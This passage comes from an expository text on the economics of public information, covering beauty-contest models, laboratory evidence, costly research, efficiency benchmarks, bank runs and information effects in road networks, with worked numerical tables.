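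In their example, z is the shared mistake, r is 0.5 and there are two agents. Each agent's private signal contains half of z plus its own noise. The central bank has two sources. The first contains ω times z, where ω (omega) measures the source's exposure to the shared mistake. The second contains an independent error and none of z. The bank can publish its best estimate from both sources, or it can publish only the second. The best estimate is more precise, but it repeats a mistake that the agents' own signals already contain.

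When ω is 1, publishing the best estimate gives welfare of −0.389 and publishing only the independent source gives −0.347, so the less precise signal is better. The best estimate here is exactly as precise as each private signal, so Svensson's comfortable margin no longer applies.

Svensson answered in a footnote that ω = ½ is more sensible, since the bank would get that value by collecting and averaging private signals. The model's formulas then give welfare of −0.20 if the bank publishes its best estimate, against −0.347 under the other policy. Morris, Shin and Tong concede that the reasonable value of ω is open to debate. Their example also supports choosing carefully what to publish rather than publishing nothing. With no public signal, each agent would follow its private signal and welfare would be −0.5, worse than under either policy.

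### What people do in the laboratory

The equilibrium weight is derived by assuming that people reason through every level of beliefs about others' beliefs. Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information*, tested this assumption with 288 participants in Strasbourg, most of them students. In each round the computer paired the participants at random and drew a hidden number between 50 and 450. Each pair saw a common signal, and each member also saw a private one. All the signals were within 10 of the hidden number and equally precise. Each participant then chose a number and lost points for its squared distance from the hidden number and from the partner's choice. The experimenters varied r, the share of the penalty that depended on the partner's choice, and estimated from the participants' choices how much weight they put on the common signal.

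The measured weights below are shown as ranges because the averages varied between sets of sessions and between the first and second halves of each task. The last column shows the fixed weight that would maximise the pair's combined points, calculated from the payoffs.

| r | Measured weight on the public signal | Equilibrium weight | Best weight for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48–0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
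| 0.25 | 0.51–0.52 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.67–0.82 | 1 | 1 |

As the theory predicts, people reacted more to the public signal when matching was more important, but they reacted less than predicted. When r was 0.25, their behaviour was hardly different from when matching didn't matter. Practice didn't close the gap for r = 0.25 or r = 0.5, even over 30 rounds. When only matching counted, players could have earned full points by all choosing the public signal, but most groups still gave some weight to their private signals. Cornand and Heinemann (2013), the published version of the study, reports the same overall pattern.

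These weights were too low, judged by the participants' own payoffs. Both partners in this experiment lose when their numbers differ, whereas in Morris and Shin's contest one agent's loss is another's gain. Following the common signal therefore benefits the pair, and the best weight for the pair is even higher than the equilibrium weight. The experiment is good evidence that wanting to match others makes people respond more to public information, but not that the participants' response was excessive for them.

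People underestimate how much a public signal reveals about others. Before any of the matching tasks, Cornand and Heinemann asked some participants to estimate the hidden number and then to guess their partner's estimate. In the second task, the private signal should have counted for 25%, because the partner couldn't see it, but it counted for about 43%. This mistake explains only part of the shortfall, and the choices look more like those of people who stop reasoning early.

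Stopping early changes the verdict on transparency. Someone who expects all the others to weight their signals by precision, and picks the best response to that, has taken what Cornand and Heinemann call a second step of reasoning. They prove that if everyone stops there, a more precise public signal never lowers welfare in the Morris and Shin model. The troublesome case with r = 0.75, q = 1 and p = 0.1 shows why:

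| Depth of reasoning | Weight on the public signal | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| First step (precision alone) | 0.09 | −0.91 |
| Second step | 0.15 | −0.95 |
| Third step | 0.20 | −1.03 |
| Equilibrium | 0.29 | −1.33 |

Welfare is −1 without the public signal, so releasing it helps people who take two steps of reasoning and harms people who take three. For r = 0.25 and r = 0.5, Cornand and Heinemann's participants mostly took fewer than two steps. More careful reasoners would be at greater risk of harm, since each further step brings them closer to the equilibrium.

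Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019) later tested a stronger matching motive, with r set at 0.85, in *Double overreaction in beauty-contests with information acquisition*. Participants played in groups of six, again with a common and a private signal of equal precision. The equilibrium weight on the common signal was 0.87. The twelve groups' average weights ranged from 0.53 to 0.84, with a mean of about 0.68. Every group gave the common signal more weight than the 0.5 justified by its precision, but less than the equilibrium weight.

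### When agents choose what to learn

So far the agents have had no control over the signals they receive. In practice, an analyst also decides how much research to do and where to look, and a public signal can change both decisions.

In another part of their experiment, Baeriswyl and colleagues had each player divide a fixed amount of attention between two sources. One source contained a large error that was the same for everyone, and the other had no shared error. Giving a source more attention made the player's own reading of it more precise. If players cared only about accuracy, they should give no attention to the source with the shared error and put a weight of 0.25 on their imprecise reading of it. With r at 0.85, the wish to match others would raise this weight to 0.43 even if nobody shifted any attention. But that wish also makes the source with the shared error the better one to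 study, and once everyone gives it their full attention, the weight rises to 0.87.

In the twelve groups that played both this version and the one with given signals, players gave the shared source about 75% of their attention and a weight of about 0.65. Both effects appeared but were weaker than predicted. Other groups, which had no motive to match, gave the shared source less attention than groups with that motive did, but more than the theoretical optimum of zero.

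How much research people do matters as well. Morris and Shin already suspected that public information would weaken the incentive to pay for private information. Economists call this crowding out. Ui (2022), in *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*, analyses it in a model where a policymaker first chooses the precision of the public signal, the agents then buy private precision, and finally everyone acts. If each unit of private precision costs c and the agents know nothing else about θ, they buy

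q = 1/√c − p/(1 − r)

or nothing if this is negative. When r is 0, each unit of public precision displaces one unit of private precision. When r is 0.75, it displaces four, because private research is of little use for predicting people who all follow the announcement.

The table applies Ui's formulas with r = 0.75 and c = 1. Net welfare is the average payoff minus the cost of research, where the average payoff is −1/4 times the squared error.

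| Public precision p | Private precision bought | Weight on the public signal | Expected squared error | Cost of research | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | −1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.6 | −1.15 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 4.0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.25 |

With p = 0.1, the squared error more than doubles, to 2.2. The same signal raises it only to 1.33 when the agents can't change their research. At p = 0.25, the agents stop doing research altogether, and the error is four times its level without an announcement.

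Yet net welfare rises with each row of the table, because the agents initially spend too much on research. Without a public signal, a little more private precision is worth four times as much to the agent who buys it as to the group, since most of the benefit comes from winning the contest at other agents' expense. A public signal reduces what agents gain from this research, so they spend less on it. Ui credits Colombo and Femminis (2008) with the general result that, if research has a constant price per unit of precision, a better public signal always raises net welfare.

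The result weakens if each extra unit of precision costs more than the one before. Agents then cut their research by less when the public signal improves, so they save less. If the total cost rises with the square of the precision, a better public signal can lower net welfare when r is above 0.75. The more steeply the cost rises, the closer this threshold gets to one half. That is the threshold in Morris and Shin's original model, where agents can't adjust their research.

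Whether a better public signal helps also depends on who bears the errors. When the analysts spend less on research, savers who rely on their estimates gain nothing and get worse estimates. If we count only accuracy, and each unit of research has the same price, a better public signal can do harm at any r above zero.

A policymaker usually won't know what research costs the agents. Ui shows that a more precise public signal is always better in this contest if such a policymaker judges each policy by its worst case over all the cost functions the model allows.

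Ui's *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022) instead lets agents learn in any way they like, at a cost proportional to how much it reduces their uncertainty. More public information then leaves each agent knowing less in total when actions are strategic complements, and more when they are substitutes. In the contest, a more precise public signal can lower net welfare once r is above about 0.38, a lower threshold than in Morris and Shin's model. The harm occurs when the public signal is already precise enough that agents do little research, so improving it can reduce their research costs only slightly. A perfectly precise signal would still be the best policy, because everyone could then choose the true value without doing any research.

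## When a strong reaction is too strong for society

In Morris and Shin's contest, agents react too strongly to public news because the group gains nothing when its members agree. But many groups gain from agreement, and some of them would do better if their members, who already react strongly to public news, reacted even more strongly.

Angeletos and Pavan built a framework that covers all these cases, including the contest. It splits the 2024 claim into two parts. Wanting to match others makes agents sensitive to public information. Whether they are too sensitive depends on how strongly they want to match others compared with how much the group benefits from agreement.

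### Two degrees of coordination

The framework has a very large number of identical agents, who each receive a private signal and all see the same public signal. Each agent's payoff can depend on its own action, the average action and how widely actions are spread. As before, r is how much an agent's best action rises when the agent expects the average action to rise by one. It is positive for strategic complements and negative for strategic substitutes.

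Let c be p/(p + q), the weight that agents who care only about accuracy would give the public signal. In equilibrium the weight is

w = c / (1 − r(1 − c))

This is the contest's formula from the last section, written with c. The best weight for the group, w*, follows the same formula with r* in place of r. Angeletos and Pavan define r* as the degree of coordination that agents would have to perceive for their own choices to produce the best result for the group.

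The size of r* depends on what different kinds of mistake cost. More weight on the public signal means more shared error and less individual error. For errors of the same size,

r* = 1 − (cost to the group of a shared error) / (cost to the group of an individual error)

If shared and individual errors do equal harm, r* is zero and the group does best when its members aim only for accuracy. If shared errors do less harm, r* is positive and the group does better when its members lean towards the public signal.

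Angeletos and Pavan prove that the response to errors in the public signal is too strong exactly when r is larger than r*. The table compares three settings in which the public signal and each private signal are equally precise, so c is 0.5.

| Setting | r | r* | w | w* | Reaction to the public signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching contest | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | too strong |
| Shops investing in a new street | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.83 | too weak |
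| Farmers selling in a competitive market | −1 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | right |

The shops are an example of what economists call an investment spillover. Each shopkeeper decides how much to spend on a shop in a new street. The return per unit spent is 0.6θ + 0.4K, where θ is the uncertain appeal of the neighbourhood and K is the average investment, and investing k costs k²/2. When the neighbours invest more, they bring more visitors, so every shopkeeper wants to invest more when the others do.

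If one shop invests a unit too much, the loss is 0.5. If all the shops do so together, each gains from the others' excess, and the loss is only 0.1 per shop. The loss per shop from a shared error is therefore a fifth of the loss from an individual one, which gives an r* of 0.8. The shopkeepers want to match one another only half as strongly as would be good for them, because none of them counts the visitors they bring to the neighbours.

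The agents also invest too little overall. If everyone knew θ, each would invest θ, but they would all do best if each invested 3θ. When the public forecast of θ rises by one, investment rises by 0.63 in equilibrium but should rise by 2.5. The agents react far too little to public news, even though they follow it more closely than its precision alone would justify and their investment swings with its errors. Angeletos and Pavan show that better public information always raises welfare in this setting, even when it makes investment more volatile.

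The farmers face the opposite incentive. They plant before they know what demand will be, and a large total harvest lowers the price, so each wants to plant less when the others plant more. They rely on their private signals, so harvests differ a good deal from farm to farm. Angeletos and Pavan find that this seemingly wasteful variation is optimal when both producers and consumers are counted, because the falling price shows each farmer what an additional sack is worth to buyers.

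When r equals r* and agents would also choose correctly with full information, as the farmers would, more information of either kind always helps. This is because the equilibrium matches the plan a team would choose, and a team can always ignore what it learns.

An outside observer could not tell some of these cases apart. If r were 0.4 in the matching contest, its agents would put a weight of 0.63 on the public signal, just like the shopkeepers. That weight is too high for the contest, where 0.5 is best, and too low for the street, where 0.83 is best. Bassetto (2024), in *More on Social Value of Information*, points out more generally that some of the terms that determine r* are pure externalities, which can't be inferred from data on behaviour because they don't affect what any agent does.

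### How large the gap has to be before a release does harm

A reaction can be too strong while the release is still worth having. Suppose agents would make the right choice if they knew θ, as in the contest, so that their only mistake is in how they weight the signals. Working through Angeletos and Pavan's formulas, a small improvement in the public signal lowers welfare only if

p/q < (1 − r)(2r − 1 − r*) / (1 − r*)

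With r* = 0, this is Svensson's condition from the last section. The right side is positive only when r is more than halfway from r* to 1. That means r has to exceed 0.5 in the contest, and 0.7 in a group that gets some real benefit from agreement and has an r* of 0.4. When r is between 0.4 and 0.7, the group's members overreact to the public signal but still gain from every improvement in it.

Private information can also do harm when agents care too little about matching. Angeletos and Pavan discuss models in which firms set prices for similar products, and price differences that reflect only the firms' different guesses distort what people buy. Agreement then matters more to the group than to each firm. In an invented example with r = 0.2, r* = 0.8 and a public signal of precision 4, the loss from imperfect information is 0.05, in units of the cost of an individual error, if firms have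 only the public signal. If each firm also receives a private signal of precision 1, the loss rises to 0.0625. Every firm knows more about costs and demand, but their prices spread out, and the harm from that spread is greater than the benefit of the better knowledge.

Someone who wants to improve matters by releasing information should prefer an announcement in such a group, but a series of private briefings in the contest.

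### Firms, and whose welfare counts

The best weight also depends on who belongs to the group. Suppose the farmers from the table form an association that cares only about their total profit. Their behaviour stays the same, with r = −1 and w = 0.33. But an overly large harvest across all farms now counts as a greater loss, because the association ignores what buyers gain from the low price. This moves r* from −1 to −2 and the best weight from 0.33 to 0.25. The farmers' reaction to the forecast is therefore too strong for the association, although it was right for producers and consumers together.

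Angeletos and Pavan find that in Cournot competition, where firms compete by choosing how much to produce, better private information about demand always raises total profits, but better public information can lower them if the firms' quantities are strong enough substitutes. A firm that privately learns of high demand can expand while the price is good, but when all firms read the same forecast of high demand, they expand together and drive the price down.

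Under Bertrand competition, firms set prices instead of quantities, and a firm wants to charge more when its rivals do. In a simple case with constant unit costs, a firm's sales fall by 1 when it raises its own price by 1 and rise by 0.8 when the average market price rises by 1. This gives an r of 0.4 and an r* for total profits of 0.8, the same values as for the shops, so the firms rely less on public information than would be best for their total profits. Angeletos and Pavan show that both kinds of information raise total profits here.

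Pooling what they know about demand therefore benefits the firms under price competition but may not under quantity competition. Their customers may disagree, because r* is so high under price competition partly because the firms would all like prices to rise together, which customers have no reason to want. A regulator deciding whether an industry may publish its forecasts would need to consider customers as well, and might reach the opposite conclusion from the firms.

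The firms' interests conflict in both industries. Relative to the response that would maximize their joint profits, they react too strongly to public information in one industry and too weakly in the other. Conflict alone therefore does not determine whether firms overreact or underreact.

### When agents would go wrong even with full information

In the contest, the harm disappears once everybody knows the truth. Angeletos and Pavan also consider agents who would choose badly even with that knowledge, because each agent's return differs from the group's.

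Suppose many sellers decide how much to advertise. An extra unit of advertising brings its seller s in new business, but a share L of this comes from customers who would otherwise have bought from the other sellers. The group as a whole gains only (1 − L)s. Advertising k units costs the seller k²/2. If k is one seller's advertising and K is the average, each seller's payoff is

sk − k²/2 − LsK

Let s and k stand for departures from what everyone expected, so that without news k stays at zero. When the sellers learn s, each chooses k = s, since the last term depends on the others. The best choice for the group would be k = (1 − L)s. On average, the release changes welfare by

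(1 − L)s² − s²/2 = (½ − L)s²

| Share taken from other sellers (L) | Sellers' response | Best response for the group | Effect of the release on welfare | Effect if sellers responded as is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | s | 0.75s | +0.25s² | +0.28s² |
| 0.50 | s | 0.50s | 0 | +0.13s² |
| 0.75 | s | 0.25s | −0.25s² | +0.03s² |

At L = 0.75, the sellers respond four times as strongly as is best for the group, and the release leaves the group worse off by 0.25s². At L = 0.25, they respond a third too strongly, and it leaves the group better off by the same amount. The group breaks even at L = 0.5, where the response is twice the best one, so in this example any smaller overreaction still leaves the group better off than if the sellers had heard nothing.

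The sellers here don't care about matching one another, so r and r* are both zero, and they divide their attention between public and private signals in the right proportion. But they react too strongly to both. Giving the news to each seller privately instead of publicly would not help, since any information about s does harm when L is above 0.5. The harm is proportional to how much uncertainty about s the announcement removes, so a noisy announcement that removes half of it does half the harm of a clear one. A tax on advertising could remove the harm altogether by bringing the sellers' return into line with the group's.

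This is probably the clearest case for the 2024 claim about conflict with social welfare, though the mechanism differs slightly from what the wording suggests. The sellers choose k = s whatever L is, but the response the group would want shrinks as the conflict grows, so the same reaction becomes increasingly excessive.

Whether information helps also depends on what it is about. In Angeletos and Pavan's example, the return to investment changes for two reasons. One raises the private and social returns equally, and information about it always helps. The other, such as a growing market distortion, raises the private return more than the social one, and information about it does harm when L exceeds 0.5. Angeletos and Pavan suggest that economists debating central-bank openness have paid too much attention to whether agents overreact to public signals in general, and too little to what causes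 the economy's ups and downs. On this view, a central bank would do good by helping firms foresee a change in productivity. They conjecture that helping firms foresee a change in distortions might not do good.

### When many follow a few

All the agents so far have been alike, and each has cared about the average of everyone else. In practice a small bank may watch one large dealer, and the dealer may watch only other dealers. Murayama (2026), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, a paper first circulated in 2025, lets each agent care about matching particular others, to different degrees. Agent i loses

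(1 − dᵢ)(aᵢ − θ)² + Σ gᵢⱼ(aᵢ − aⱼ)²

where gᵢⱼ is how much i wants to match j, the sum runs over the other agents, and dᵢ is the total of i's links. Being far from a neighbour is a real loss here, with no winner on the other side, so the group does benefit from agreement. If everyone has links of the same total strength, public information always raises welfare, and by more when the links are stronger.

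The result changes when the links point towards a few agents. In Murayama's example, Bob and Carol care mostly about matching each other, with a link of 0.95 in each direction. Ann has a link of 0.2 to Bob, and neither of them has a link to her. Each private signal is 19 times as precise as the public one. If all three agents cared only about accuracy, each would give the public signal a weight of 0.05.

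Bob gives the public signal a weight of 0.51. If Bob wants to rely slightly more on this signal, which Carol also sees, Carol relies on it more too. That gives Bob a further reason to rely on it, and with links this strong, the feedback greatly increases the weight they both give it. Bob's expected squared error rises from 1 to 5.2, in units of the private signal's error variance. Bob doesn't mind much, since Carol makes nearly the same error, but Ann now has to choose between staying near the truth and staying near Bob. The table applies Murayama's payoff formula to the example, in the same units.

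| | Payoff without the public signal | Payoff with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1.20 | −1.61 | −0.41 |
| Bob | −1.95 | −0.71 | +1.24 |
| Carol | −1.95 | −0.71 | +1.24 |

Ann, Bob and Carol together gain about 2.06 from the release, although Ann herself loses 0.41. Each additional follower in Ann's position would also lose 0.41, and Bob and Carol would gain no more than before. With six such followers, including Ann, the gains and losses almost cancel, and with seven the release lowers the total.

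Bob overreacts even when judged by the group's total payoff. Murayama calculates the weights that would maximise that total, and with only one follower, Bob's should be about 0.47. He should stay closer to the truth for his follower's sake, but he has no reason of his own to do so.

The harm requires rather special conditions. Ann can lose only if private signals are at least about 4.2 times as precise as the public one. The total can fall only if some agents are both strongly linked to each other and widely followed, and it never falls when every link is equally strong in both directions. Murayama argues that trading networks for assets sold directly between dealers often do have a small, dense core and many followers. A regulator who doesn't know the shape of the network can't be sure whether its links allow the total to fall.

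Ann would also withhold the public signal if she alone held it and could decide beforehand whether to publish it. She gets −1.15 by keeping it and −1.61 by publishing it, although publishing would raise the total by far more than her private use of it does. Murayama describes this as a source of too little sharing. Groups of this kind can therefore have too much public information when many follow a few, and too little when the followers hold it.

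### Runs and attacks

Angeletos and Pavan assume that there is only one equilibrium, and they say in their conclusion that their results depend on this assumption. When agents want strongly enough to do the same thing, there may be several equilibria, and agents may jump from one to another as well as adjust their actions in response to news.

Bank runs are the standard example. Let θ be the bank's strength, defined as the share of depositors who must withdraw for it to fail. If θ is above 1, the bank survives even if everyone withdraws, and if θ is zero or less, it fails even if no one does. Between these values, the bank's survival depends on how many depositors withdraw. If they all know that θ is 0.5, it makes sense for each to withdraw if the others do and to stay if the others stay. The same model describes speculators who attack a currency that a central bank has promised to defend.

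Morris and Shin showed in 1998 that a little private uncertainty can remove this ambiguity. If depositors have slightly different estimates of θ, they can't be sure what the others will do, and only one equilibrium remains. Public information can bring the ambiguity back. Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices* (2006), state the condition for a model in which every agent has a private signal of precision q and sees a public signal of precision p. There is a single equilibrium, whatever the public signal turns out to be, if and only if

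p / √q ≤ √(2π) ≈ 2.51

The public signal's precision must be at most about two and a half times the square root of the private signals' precision. A precise public signal makes it easy for people to predict one another, but precise private signals make it hard because people then rely on information that others don't have.

Because of the square root, the public signal can cause trouble even when it is no more accurate than the private ones. The table gives the typical errors in percentage points of depositors.

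| Typical error of each private signal | Smallest typical error of the public signal that keeps the equilibrium unique |
|---|---|
| 20 | 28 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 14 |
| 1 | 6 |

In the last row, a public report could be nearly six times as inaccurate as each depositor's own estimate and still be precise enough to create several equilibria.

Suppose a depositor gains as much by withdrawing in time as they lose by withdrawing needlessly. Suppose also that private estimates and the public report are both typically off by 10 points, and that the report puts the bank's strength at 0.5. Then p/√q is 10, far above the limit. With the same report and the same private estimates, practically everyone withdraws in one equilibrium and practically nobody does in another.

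Outcomes become very sensitive to the public report well before the limit. In the same example, a bank fails if its strength is below a critical level, which is 0.5 when the public report is 0.5. If the report is one percentage point gloomier, the critical level rises, and some banks that would have survived fail.

| p/√q | Rise in the critical strength after a report that is one point gloomier |
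|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 points |
| 2.0 | 3.9 points |
| 2.4 | about 15 points |

Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, had already found the corresponding rule for the case where all signals become increasingly precise. Several equilibria return if the variance of the public signal's error shrinks faster than the square root of the variance of the private signals' errors. Hellwig traced this to people's beliefs about one another's beliefs. The same condition determines whether the depositors come close to common knowledge, in which everyone knows the bank's strength, knows that the others know it, and so on.

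#### Prices and crowds as public signals

A public signal can come from a market as well as from an authority. In another version of Angeletos and Werning's model, agents first trade an asset whose value depends on θ, and everyone can then see its price. The price reflects what individual traders know, so it becomes more accurate when they are better informed. If the precision of private signals doubles, the precision of the price quadruples. Good private information then no longer has a stabilising effect, because it also produces a price that everyone can use to predict what others will do. With little enough noise, there are always several equilibria.

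Much the same happens when people watch one another directly, as when depositors see reports of a queue outside the bank. A noisy public signal of how many are attacking also becomes more precise as private information improves, and several equilibria appear when either source of noise is small. Angeletos and Werning add that less noise can make the outcome more sensitive to irrelevant shocks even with only one equilibrium. In these cases, the transparency is about people's actions, as with live trading data or a visible withdrawal count, and it can arise without anyone deciding to release information.

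Secrecy does not guarantee stability either. Lukyanov and Yosifov (2026), in *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection*, study a currency attack in which the defender steps in only when its own signal is in a middle range. The attackers don't see the defence, and there is no public signal. They prove that for some parameter values there are exactly three equilibria of the simplest kind, in which all attackers use the same cutoff and attack below it.

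#### How much conflict a run needs

Depositors in a bank run may have almost no conflict of interest. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026) give an example with two depositors in *Similarity of Information in Games*. Running always pays 0. Staying pays θ if the other stays and θ − 1 if the other runs, where θ is now the health of the bank and can be 1½, ½ or −½. When θ is ½, each gets ½ if both stay and 0 if both run. Both prefer the outcome in which they stay, but both running is still an equilibrium because a depositor who stays alone loses ½.

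A run of this kind is a failure to coordinate, like that of the two friends who miss each other at the station. It is a serious exception to the idea that conflicting objectives make a system sensitive to released information. In a currency attack, the speculators also share an objective, since they all want the attack to succeed. Their conflict is with the country whose currency they attack.

More correlated signals do not always make a larger bank run possible. Basak and colleagues use the example to test a common explanation of recent runs, that people panic together because they all read the same things. In the example, a depositor with the middle signal may be willing to run only if the other depositor is likely enough to run too. Correlation can rise because depositors with a good signal are paired less often with someone who has a bad signal and more often with someone who has a middle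 one. A depositor with the middle signal then has more reason to think the other is optimistic, and may stay.

Basak and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of such games, more equilibria become possible, both better and worse ones, when every signal makes the person who receives it think it more likely that the others have seen the same thing. A planner should therefore want depositors' information to be less alike if she expects them to settle on the worst equilibrium, and more alike if she expects the best. The theory does not determine whether they will settle on the worst or the best.

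Public information can also be wrong. In a model from *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026), all depositors see the same noisy signal, and for a middle range of signals there is one equilibrium with a run and one without. If the signal is bad enough, depositors run even on a strong bank. The strong bank suspends payments and later reopens, but a solvent bank with lower reserves can fail because of the mistake.

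It is hard to say how close real banks are to any of these thresholds. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) objects that predictions from this type of model are only as credible as their assumptions about who receives which signals and how noisy those signals are. In March 2023, depositors of Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day, while many of them were following the news on social media. They were reading official statements, private messages and each other's posts, and the run itself changed the content of all three, so it is hard to sort this information into a p and a q.

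Bank runs do not require human panic. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated a bank for twelve rounds with fifteen depositors, all played by the same language model. The bank was viable if they left their money in, and no agent had instructions to cause trouble. Each depositor saw its own position and the bank's public accounts from the previous round. Across seven models, the bank failed in 77% of episodes. That figure fell to 26% when depositors could form coalitions whose members committed to leaving their money in and could see who else had joined. Runs became rarer when coalition members had more information about one another, though they had also made a commitment. Fu and colleagues did not vary how precise the accounts were, so the result does not test the threshold above.

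## Crowding on roads and other shared resources

Unlike depositors, who run because others run, drivers try to avoid one another. The more cars take a road, the more reason each driver has to choose a different one, so route choices are strategic substitutes. Agents whose actions are substitutes put less weight on public signals, but accurate traffic news can still make every journey longer, even when each driver makes the best possible use of it.

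### A shortcut that slows everyone down

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every driver's journey take longer. Weller presents a version by Kelly (1991) and supposes that the extra road was always there but drivers have only now learned about it.

Six cars travel from s to t, through either u or v. The roads from s to u and from v to t crowd easily, and each takes 10x time units when x cars use it. The roads from u to t and from s to v each take 50 + x time units. Three cars take each route, and every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 time units.

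Then all six drivers learn of a link from u to v that takes 10 + x. A driver who has been going through u can turn onto the link and finish the trip in 30 + 11 + 40 = 81. This saves that driver 2 but puts a fourth car on the road from v to t, so the three drivers already using that road now need 93. One of them can cut this to 92 by going through u and taking the link as well. After that, every route takes 92 and nobody gains by switching.

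Kelly also considers a link that everyone knows about but that may have roadworks. It takes 10 + x + R, where R is 0 or 30 with equal probability. If nobody knows R, the link takes 25 + x on average, which is too slow to be worth using, and every trip takes 83. If everyone knows R, trips still take 83 when there are roadworks but take 92 when the link is clear, so the expected time rises to 87.5.

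Drivers who wanted to minimise the total delay would not use the link even on clear days, because any use of it raises the total above 6 × 83 = 498. News about roadworks would therefore not change their routes or increase their delay.

Drivers may also care about others. The next table extends Kelly's example by letting each driver count a minute of other people's delay as some fraction of a minute of their own. It treats traffic as a continuous flow, so the number of cars on the link can be fractional. All drivers know R.

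| Weight on others' delay | Cars using the link on clear days | Average time on clear days | Average time over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 92.0 | 87.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 88.6 | 85.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 85.4 | 84.2 |
| 0.5 or more | 0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |

The more the drivers' objectives conflict with social welfare, the more cars switch roads in response to the announcement, and all of that switching is excessive. Sensitivity to the news rises gradually on these roads as drivers become more selfish, whereas in the guessing game it jumped at a threshold.

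### Which road networks are vulnerable

In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) study what happens when only some drivers learn of additional roads. The paradox occurs when those drivers end up with longer journeys than before.

In one of their examples, drivers can take a highway or go through a town. The town has two approach roads and two exit roads. With x units of traffic, the travel times are as follows:

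- The highway takes x.
- The old approach takes x + 0.75, and the new approach takes x/2.
- The north exit takes 4x/3, and the south exit always takes 2.

Group A has 3.25 units of traffic and knows only the highway, the old approach and the north exit. Group B has 1 unit and knows only the highway, the new approach and the south exit. At first every journey takes 2.5. Then group A learns of the new approach, and 1.5 units of its traffic take that road to reach the north exit. This slows the new approach so much that group B moves to the highway. Every journey now takes 2.75, so learning of the new approach has made group A's own journeys longer.

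Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in a network where every route includes at least one road that no other route uses, as with several separate highways running side by side. It also cannot happen when networks of this type are joined end to end. The town's network does not qualify because its approaches and exits combine into four routes, none of which includes a road that the other routes don't use. Kelly's network does not qualify either if cars can use the link in both directions.

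More networks are safe if only one group lacks complete information and then receives all of it. In that case, the only networks at risk are those where two routes use the same road in opposite directions, which include Kelly's network but not the town.

Few real road networks belong to the smaller safe class, and Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is difficult to rule out in practice. But their theorem establishes only that each remaining network has some combination of travel times that would produce the paradox, not how common those combinations are. They also show that differences in what drivers know do not worsen the worst case for selfish driving. Roughgarden and Tardos had already proved that if delays rise linearly with traffic, selfish driving takes at most a third more total time than the best possible plan. In Kelly's example, drivers lose about 11%.

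### One informed driver and many

De Palma, Arnott and Lindsey (1991) questioned whether telling drivers about the day's traffic, rather than about which roads exist, necessarily reduces congestion. In their model of the morning rush hour, commuters choose when to leave and which of two routes to take, and the capacity of each route varies unpredictably. Telling everyone the exact capacities lowers the expected cost of travel, but imperfect information can raise it, because commuters may change their departure times in ways that make the congestion worse.

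Liu, Amin and Schwartz (2016) point out in *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Congestion Games* that this model mainly covers two extremes, one informed driver and a fully informed population. Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2018) analyze the cases in between for drivers choosing a route in *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games*. In their opening example, there are two roads, each with a travel cost of 20 when empty. The first road has an accident on one day in five. Each road's cost rises with x, the share of all traffic that uses it. The increase is x on the first road on normal days and 3x after an accident, and always 2x on the second road. The table applies their formulas.

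| Share of drivers who know about accidents | Added cost for an informed driver | Added cost for an uninformed driver |
|---|---|---|
| One driver | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 27% or more | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The informed drivers' advantage shrinks as more drivers learn of the damage, and it disappears once 27% of them know. Everyone is still better off than when nobody knew, because the informed drivers leave the damaged road to the others. The informed drivers' costs rise from 0.64 to 0.77, so if we looked only at them, we might wrongly conclude that spreading the news had hurt the group.

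The news helps in this case because selfish drivers already divide themselves between the two roads as a planner would. When both roads take equally long, an additional driver adds equally to other people's delay on either one. In Kelly's network, by contrast, with three cars on each old route, extra traffic on the route with the link adds to others' delay at a rate of 60 per car, compared with 33 on the old routes. Drivers ignore this difference, so they overuse the link.

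Liu and colleagues study roads that take different amounts of time when empty, 19 and 21 minutes in their numerical example. They find that as more drivers are informed, total travel time can start to rise while informed drivers still have an advantage. In that range, each uninformed driver would benefit from getting the information but would increase the total. However, the uninformed drivers in their solution do not take into account that informed drivers' choices depend on whether there is an accident. If they do, as in the model of Wu and colleagues, the harm nearly disappears. With an accident on one day in five, the average trip takes 23.94 minutes when nobody is informed and 23.64 when everyone is. Informing about 29% of drivers is best, but it shortens the average trip by less than a second compared with informing everyone.

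De Palma, Lindsey and Picard (2008) argue in *Risk aversion, the value of information and traffic equilibrium* that averages can also hide losses among drivers who dislike uncertainty. In an invented example of their model, 100 drivers choose between a fast road and a safe one. With n cars on it, the fast road takes 30 + n/5 minutes on bad days, but on good days it takes 15 minutes whatever the traffic. The safe road always takes 20 + n/5 minutes, where n is the number of cars on that road. Without news of whether the day is good or bad, the 50 most cautious drivers take the safe road and always need 30 minutes.

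If everyone learns each morning what kind of day it is, they all take the fast road on good days and need 15 minutes. On bad days, 75 of them crowd onto the safe road, and both roads take 35 minutes. A cautious driver whose trip always took 30 minutes without the news now needs either 15 or 35. Most people would welcome this change, but someone who must be at work within half an hour might not. If only one driver had the news, that driver would need 15 minutes on good days and 30 on bad ones, which is better than when everyone has the news or no one does. De Palma, Lindsey and Picard show that free information can leave drivers as a group worse off if enough of them are very averse to risk.

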